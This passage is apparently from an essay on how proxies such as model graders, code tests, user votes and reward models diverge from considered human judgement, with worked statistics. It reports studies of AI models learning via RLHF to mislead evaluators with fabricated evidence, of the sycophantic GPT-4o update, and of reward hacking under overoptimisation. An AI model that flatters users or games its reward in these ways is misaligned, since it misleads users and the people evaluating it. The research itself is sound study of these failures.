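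OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 for 220 of the tasks. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts and 70.8% between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the AI's work wins, 0 if the human's wins and 0.5 for a tie. They define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a tie and a win for the human count as 0.5 agreement.

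The gap is larger than it looks because a coin toss between the two pieces of work would get 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that and the grader 15.7, about three quarters as much. Even 50% is too low a baseline when an AI system is weak. If experts preferred the human's work 80% of the time, a grader that always chose it without reading anything would score 80%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues consider it less suitable because their verdicts are ordered, although a weighted version exists for such scales.

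The grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on systems from companies other than OpenAI. It did worse on OpenAI's more capable models, as self-preference would predict. But experts also agreed less with each other about capable models, presumably because the choices were harder, so the grader's lower agreement alone wouldn't show a bias. The figures exclude 12 tasks that the grader couldn't judge reliably, for instance because they required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over the grader.

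A more extreme case arises when a system uses the grader to produce its answers. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took entries to a 2024 search competition and re-ordered each system's results using Umbrela, a model grader that judges whether a document is relevant to a query. This improved the results according to human assessors too.

But Umbrela overrated the improved systems. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 with Umbrela, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant documents come first. The same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgements. Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the re-ordering. If the health assistant wrote several drafts and sent the one its grader scored highest, the company could have the same problem. The company would need a different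 grader, or preferably clinicians, to find out how much choosing drafts this way improved the answers.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic code tests, like model graders, can be proxies for human judgement. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It counts a problem as solved if an AI system's change to the code passes the tests. Maintainers would also want the code to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave other functions intact.

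METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing SWE-bench with being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

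METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. This reduced the average amount by which the models' test scores exceeded their approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24 (standard error 2.7). The adjustment makes sense if the maintainers rejected some human changes for arbitrary reasons. If they instead had higher standards than the people who accepted those changes, the tests overrate human code as well.

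Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that AI models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

An earlier METR study compared tests with code review on 18 tasks. It covered one model, and METR's own researchers reviewed the code. The human-written changes also averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

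Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution among them to only one problem.

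### Is human agreement a fair standard?

Researchers often consider a grader good enough if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls human agreement a realistic reference point for graders. The idea is that a grader shouldn't be expected to match one physician perfectly when a second physician wouldn't.

Some graders meet this standard. HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which a grader decides whether an answer meets criteria written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, checked the benchmark's GPT-4.1 grader on 3,000 examples. It used macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts even if one is much rarer. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. The table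 compares this with GDPval and with two of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, where the figures are for the best grader:

| Task | Measure | Grader and people | People and each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench sample | Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Answers to technical questions | Kappa | 0.620 | 0.562 |
| PandaLM | Kappa | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| GDPval | Average agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |

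One problem with the standard is that it is easier to meet when people disagree more with each other. In the two rows with kappas, the grader agrees with people more closely on PandaLM than on the technical questions, but it meets the standard only on the technical questions, where people disagreed more. A company that wrote vague criteria would make the standard easier to meet in the same way.

A model grader can agree with a physician more often than two physicians agree with each other. Suppose each physician matches the verdict a large panel would give on 87% of the criteria, and physicians' mistakes are independent. Two physicians agree when both match the panel or both differ from it, which happens 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time. A grader that always gave the panel's verdict would agree with a single physician 87% of the time. A grader that agrees with a single physician only 77% of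 the time is about as accurate as one physician.

That may be good enough for judging a single answer. Over thousands of answers, though, the mistakes of many physicians partly cancel out, while one model grader may repeat the same mistake throughout.

The physicians' mistakes in HealthBench seem to be the kind that could cancel out. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Only 2.4% of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. The criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones.

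Their data also show why raw agreement is a bad measure for this comparison. Physicians agreed with each other on 77.5% of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them almost as often. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, because it would never identify an unmet criterion.

The standard for accepting a model grader can be lenient. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians checked 159 answers, and the researchers compared each physician with the other two. A grader passed if its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average score. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because small samples produce wider intervals, which are more likely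 to include the average.

A grader can also match physicians on criteria that don't suit the patients. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had Japanese physicians adapt 79 HealthBench consultations to their country's medicines, guidelines and emergency services, then graded 18 AI models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. The ranking of the models stayed fairly similar (a tau of 0.82), but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, compared with 7.3% when the grader judged the same thing again. Some translated criteria penalised advice that was correct in Japan.

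A grader's agreement with experts can change, and so can the experts' agreement with each other. *RubricsTree* (2026) raised a grader's kappa with experts from 0.43 to 0.79 by organising the criteria differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing more than doubled when a case had missing context or ambiguous wording, but didn't change when the medical question had no settled answer. Physicians would probably agree more often if they had the missing context, and a grader that matches them now might no longer do so.

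## Where do people's ratings depart from their considered judgement?

A grader that matched people perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. To find those mistakes, researchers have to compare people's ratings with something better. Nobody observes Y\*, so every study uses a stand-in for it, such as an answer key, a crowd's verdict or what the same people report weeks later. Some of these stand-ins are much more trustworthy than others.

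### Three minutes to check a long story

Answer keys are the simplest stand-in for considered judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used them to test what happens when a model learns from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to give answers the reward model scores highly.

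One task was to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The 35 evaluators, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes per question. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and about 34 tests per problem served as the answer key. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

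| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general chatbot votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

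Training barely changed how often the answers were correct. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average bridge error therefore changed by roughly −0.06 to −0.14. Anyone comparing the two versions by their ratings would have seen an improvement that was mostly not real. In the second row, the evaluators ended up performing worse than chance.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. But the programs had become harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

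More evaluators wouldn't have helped much with the programs, because the evaluators shared many of their mistakes. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but an evaluator's verdict correlated with the answer key at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the verdicts had in common, they would have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24.

The time limit was also tight. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, so evaluators would have had to read about 1,250 words a minute to finish one. They had to skim or search for the relevant passage, which made a fabricated quotation hard to catch.

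### What survived the replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's training code. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

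They reran the first of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original, it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story clearly mattered, although the other changes may also have helped.

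Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two set-ups. In the programming task, they found the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but does less to weaken the evidence about ratings. Whatever made the models persuasive, real evaluators read their wrong answers and approved more of them. The experiment shows that a short check can fail badly when answers are wrong but well argued, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training produces such answers.

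### Length, formatting and confidence

People can also prefer an answer for its style. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that people approved flawed answers that were assertive, and Kabir and colleagues, who found the same for flawed answers that were long. Surface features alone predicted about two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench.

This is a problem for leaderboards that rank systems by popular vote. The operators of Chatbot Arena also publish rankings adjusted for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The idea is to estimate how much these features help an answer win, then remove that help. With length as the only feature, the model is:

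log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose the new version of the health assistant wins 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 means it would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

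Whether 54% is closer to Y\* than 60% depends on why voters liked the longer answers. If those answers contained more useful detail, the adjustment removes some real quality, but if voters merely took length as a sign of effort, the adjustment is right. The company can't tell which from the votes alone, but it could have careful raters judge a sample of the same pairs and estimate the effect of length again. If the effect is 0.10 for these raters, only the other 0.15 looks like a mistake, and the new version should win about 56% of the time.

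The adjustment also can't remove a preference for something it doesn't measure, such as confidence. A confident false answer may have the same length and number of headings as a cautious true one.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but point out that the approval came from users, not paid annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

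OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to ChatGPT made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them when that isn't warranted. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

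Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI put the users' reactions ahead of the testers' unease and released the model.

The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly, for instance by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

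Here OpenAI's own later verdict, based partly on its written guidelines for model behaviour, stands in for the idealised judgement. The company published no figures, so we can't tell how much users liked the update or how large the gap was. Users reacted to replies in their own conversations, while the testers spent a long time with the model and knew the guidelines. Either difference could explain why the testers noticed something that the users didn't.

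Users' feedback still had some use. It was among the signals that OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, when it discovered the problem. OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up seems harder to interpret, because a user may give one for a good answer or a merely pleasant one.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a model's release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

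### Experiments on flattering advice

Several experiments have since measured what flattery does to ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI model over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were on seven-point scales when the AI approved:

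| | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the approving AI more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with an approving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Using a warm rather than a neutral tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human.

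For the imagined conflicts, the stand-in for Y\* is the verdict of readers on the Reddit forum from which the researchers took the stories. These readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, yet participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted this verdict. The readers had heard only one side of each conflict, but it was the side of the person they blamed.

The third experiment has no such stand-in, because nobody judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. If a participant had behaved well, the approving version was right and the critical one was wrong. The experiment shows that approval raises ratings and hardens people's views, but it does not show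 that participants preferred the worse advice.

A neutral AI would be a fairer comparison, but Cheng and colleagues didn't include one, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the large effects in the table come from the critical replies.

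People often don't notice the flattery. A summary of Cheng and colleagues' work by Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is because the models rarely told users directly that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model's reply called this unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The preprint reports that participants called flattering and non-flattering replies objective about equally often, so a company that asked raters whether a reply was objective might learn little.

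More flattery doesn't always mean higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, from one that put accuracy first to one that put agreement first. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy-first instructions, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with the most sycophantic instructions.

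About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get comments on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough. Each version had only about 50 people per task, so the study could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation.

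The people in this study discussed different questions from those in the answer key. Whether a four-day week should be standard has no answer key, so a low rating for the accuracy-first version wasn't a mistake about its accuracy. For the emails, the stand-in was a model's scores of the final drafts. These scores didn't differ significantly between the versions, so the less popular version didn't clearly help people write better.

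### Satisfaction today and three weeks later

Ibrahim and colleagues followed four groups, 1,364 people in total, for three weeks. Three of the groups talked to an AI every other day about matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The first group's AI was sycophantic, the second's was neutral and gave several perspectives, and the third's challenged them. The fourth group had no AI.

The people with the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). They didn't spend less time with other people.

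These later reports are a rather indirect stand-in for a considered judgement about the AI, because participants said how they felt about their friends and family, not whether they still thought the advice was good. Their opinion of the AI didn't get much worse either. Most of their ratings of the conversations were flat or declined slightly, and they felt increasingly understood by the AI. If flattery harmed them, they seem not to have connected the harm with the AI, so waiting three weeks before asking for a rating might not have revealed the problem.

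A more specific question might be more informative than asking whether a conversation was helpful. In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then rated the kinds of support it gave. The sycophantic AI scored much higher for emotional support and for making people feel good about themselves, but the two did not differ significantly for practical advice or new perspectives. A company that wants to know about the advice could ask about it separately.

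Evidence from ordinary use is less controlled but covers far more people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations. The severe form of each risk occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

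The researchers then classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind. They gave one much less often when there were signs that they had already acted against their own values, for instance by sending an AI-drafted message they later regretted. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, they again gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

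The stand-ins for considered judgement are the classifier's verdict and any regret that users voiced. Nobody asked these users for another rating later. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation on its own, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. The low ratings partly reflect how the group was selected, because regret was one of the signs that put a conversation in it. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, and they fit the idea that people can't mark an answer down for a mistake they still believe.

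### Does asking people to think again help?

The best test would have the same people rate the same answers twice, first quickly and then with time and information. None of these studies did that. Cheng and colleagues came close unintentionally, because at the end they told participants whether their AI had been set up to agree or disagree. Asking for a second rating at that point would have taken little effort and shown how many people stood by their first.

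Asking people to reconsider does not always produce a more considered judgement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People did not report the swap in 91% of these cases, and many explained why the rejected response was better. One participant praised a response as specific and accurate even though it called Lucifer a planet.

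This suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that somebody weighed the answers carefully, since people may be defending whatever they think they chose. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so people had to remember the other to notice the swap, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

The choices were not very reliable either. They matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. To get more considered ratings, the company has to give people new information, such as the full source, the other person's side of a quarrel or what happened next.

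### When the first reaction is good enough

Quick votes can still contain useful information about correctness. In their corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues used a reward model trained on quick votes from Chatbot Arena. Once the reward model was given the stories, training against it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Most of the votes had nothing to do with these stories, so the reward model had presumably learned something general about what makes an answer right.

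An immediate preference also arguably deserves respect even when longer reflection would change it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three AIs and pick one to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day and gets it hasn't made a mistake, and a panel that marked the reply down for lacking advice would be penalising it for leaving out something the person didn't ask for.

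Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of people who let an AI decide for them. These people's high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer, which the researchers consider harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

I find this argument convincing for comfort, tone and taste, where the user's reaction is much of what the company wants to measure. It's weaker when a preference rests on a false belief, since the person would probably drop the preference on learning the truth. It also doesn't cover effects on people who can't rate the response, such as someone who never gets an apology after a quarrel with the user.

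### Which tasks have the largest gap?

The gap between quick and considered ratings should be small when raters can see everything that matters and have time to check it. It should grow when checking takes longer than they have, when the answer concerns their own conduct, or when the consequences come later or fall on someone else. These are plausible guesses for five requests, not measurements:

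| Request | What the user can judge at once | What the user may miss | Likely gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert a recipe from cups to grams | Whether the amounts are right, with a quick check | Very little | Small |
| Cheer me up after a bad day | Whether it worked | Effects of relying on it for months | Small for one reply |
| Find a figure in a 200-page report | Whether the answer is clear | An invented quotation | Large |
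| Tell me who was right in a quarrel | Whether the reply feels fair | The other person's side | Large |
| Should I stretch my sore calf? | Whether the advice is easy to follow | A blood clot | Large |

The size of the gap also depends on who rates the answer. A clinician would probably recognise the danger in the last row, but might judge the second row less accurately than the user does. A stranger rating the answer about the quarrel has less reason to favour the user, but still hears only one side.

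When a company compares two versions of a model that are equally flattering, the effect of the flattery largely cancels out, as does any bridge error that is the same for both. But the updated GPT-4o was more flattering than the version it replaced, so this fault improved its results in the A/B test.

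## What happens when a system is optimised against the proxy?

In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings helped to train the model as well as test it. Once a company uses a proxy to pick answers or train a model, it changes which answers users see, and a proxy that was accurate before can become inaccurate for two reasons. Picking the highest-scoring answers favours those whose scores happen to be too high. Training can also lead the model to produce answers unlike any the company checked.

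### The best of 16 drafts

Suppose the health assistant writes 16 drafts of each reply and sends the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling, with n = 16). Suppose also that the drafts' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each score equals the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 on average. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the winner's expected true quality is about 1.25.

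Choosing this way is still worthwhile. A random draft has an expected quality of 0 and one chosen by a perfect judge would have an expected quality of 1.77, so the company gets 71% of the possible gain. But it shouldn't report 2.5 as the assistant's quality.

The winning draft's score is inflated even if the bridge assumption holds. Suppose the score is a single clinician's rating, and clinicians' errors average out to zero for every draft. Each draft's average rating across clinicians is then exactly right, but the company picked the winner because one clinician's rating was high. A second clinician, who hasn't seen the first rating, would give the winner 1.25 on average. If all clinicians made the same errors, the second one would also give it 2.5. Fresh ratings of the winners therefore correct for noise but not for a shared bias.

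*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal, independent errors. When a score is above average, the share of the excess expected to reflect true quality is the variance of the quality divided by the variance of the score. Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so choosing from more drafts can waste effort but can't make the answers worse on average.

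### Rare, large errors

With other kinds of error, it can. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 drafts in 1,000, and the remaining one gets an undeserved bonus of anywhere from 0 to 1,000 points, regardless of its quality. The table compares the winner's expected true quality under the two kinds of error:

| Drafts to choose from | Normal errors | Rare, large errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
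| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | About 0 |

With 16 drafts, the second proxy is better, because 98% of the time none of them has a bonus. With 10,000 drafts, about ten have one, and the draft with the largest bonus is chosen however bad it is. Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

A routine check would favour the wrong proxy. A random sample of 100 drafts has a 90% chance of including none with a bonus, and the second proxy's scores would then match true quality perfectly. The first proxy's correlation with true quality is only 0.71.

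On a scale from 0 to 1, no error can be as large as in this example, but a small error can be enough. If honest answers rarely score above 0.9, an answer that the grader wrongly scores 1.0 will outscore the honest ones almost every time it turns up.

### Good correlation, poor choices

Even without such tricks, a grader can correlate fairly well with the reference labels and still be bad at picking answers. Suppose there are two questions with two answers each. The true ratings are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first question and 0.3 and 0.2 for the second, and the grader gives 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation across all four answers is 0.95, but the grader picks the worse answer both times. The correlation is high because the grader correctly scores the first question's answers above the second's, but this doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

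Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, from policies like those in the earlier Arena experiment. The paper compared GPT-5's scores for the answers with stored labels, which Landesberg also regards as a proxy for true quality. The scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

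Ties were part of the problem. The grader used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. Calibration with a rising curve barely helped, since it can't reorder answers or separate ties.

Landesberg also tried five graders on 500 of the prompts:

| Grader | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
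| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns have similar values. This is expected from the normal example, where the share of the possible gain (71%) equals the correlation between score and quality (0.71). A company can therefore use the correlation within prompts to forecast roughly how much of the possible gain best-of-n will achieve.

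Asking the grader to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% of pairs and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. But some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made them easy to judge. When the grader had to choose among four answers on a fixed budget, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores.

### How many drafts help?

When an imperfect grader chooses among a system's drafts, there may be a best number of drafts, beyond which adding more makes the chosen one worse. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 1, the system's guesses are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader wrongly gives higher scores to guesses closer to 3. The guess it picks from four averages about 1, the right answer. Its pick from 16 averages about 1.8, and its pick from several thousand is almost exactly 3, which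 is farther from 1 than a typical single guess.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a richer version of this case, in which both the system and the grader predict a number from many inputs. With more samples, the error keeps falling if the grader's target is close enough to the truth, but falls at first and then rises if the target is too far away.

They also vary how strictly the system follows the scores. At a temperature of zero it always takes the top-scoring sample, and at higher temperatures it sometimes takes others. Strict selection tolerates less error in the grader, so for a given number of samples the best temperature can be above zero. The most accurate grader isn't always the most useful. If the system's guesses are too low on average and it follows the scores only loosely, a grader that aims too high can correct them better than an accurate one.

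The researchers saw the same patterns when Llama 3 8B answered school mathematics problems and Mistral 7B graded the answers. In slides on the paper, Halder and Pehlevan add that strict selection is risky when bad answers tend to get unusually extreme scores. Such scores also caused the failure in the example with rare, large errors.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Training usually changes a system more than choosing among a few drafts does. Researchers often measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average the logarithms, weighting each answer by its probability under the new policy. In the calf example, the probability of the doctor-first answer fell from 80% to 30% and that of the other answer rose from 20% to 70%, so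 the divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. For choosing the best of n drafts (best-of-n), the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16.

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on how true quality changes with this distance. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

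The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels led to better gold scores.

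Normal, independent errors can't make true quality fall, so the fall must have had another cause. The proxies may have had heavy-tailed errors, or training may have found answers that only the proxies scored highly. The gold judge was also a model, so the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. People might not have liked the answers produced when the gold judge's scores peaked.

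Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar formula fits methods that learn directly from preference data, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Training the proxy on more labels raises the peak gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the predicted effect of labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the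 variation in peak gains and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that result doesn't clearly favour their formula. It did fit significantly better than the plain logarithm for the larger proxies.

If the gain is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that a company should let the assistant move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of labels grows.

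### What a good correlation can guarantee

Since training can turn a rare, overrated answer into the standard reply, a guarantee also has to limit how far the policy moves.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as the assistant before training, and call a score a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. In their terms, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For an assistant that gives one reply per prompt, their main theorem says:

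true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own score under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's answers, minus 1. The theorem requires that the new policy gives only answers the base policy could also give. Unlike the 2e limit, it doesn't require a maximum error for every answer.

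If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² has to reach 4 for a proxy gain of 1.2, the guaranteed gain is zero. If training turns an answer that appeared once in 1,000 replies into the only answer, χ² is 999, and the theorem guarantees a true gain only if the proxy has risen by more than about 19 standard deviations. The KL divergence for the same change is only 6.9, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² instead.

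They compared the two penalties in a chatbot experiment where a larger reward model supplied the true reward:

| Training | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| None (base policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
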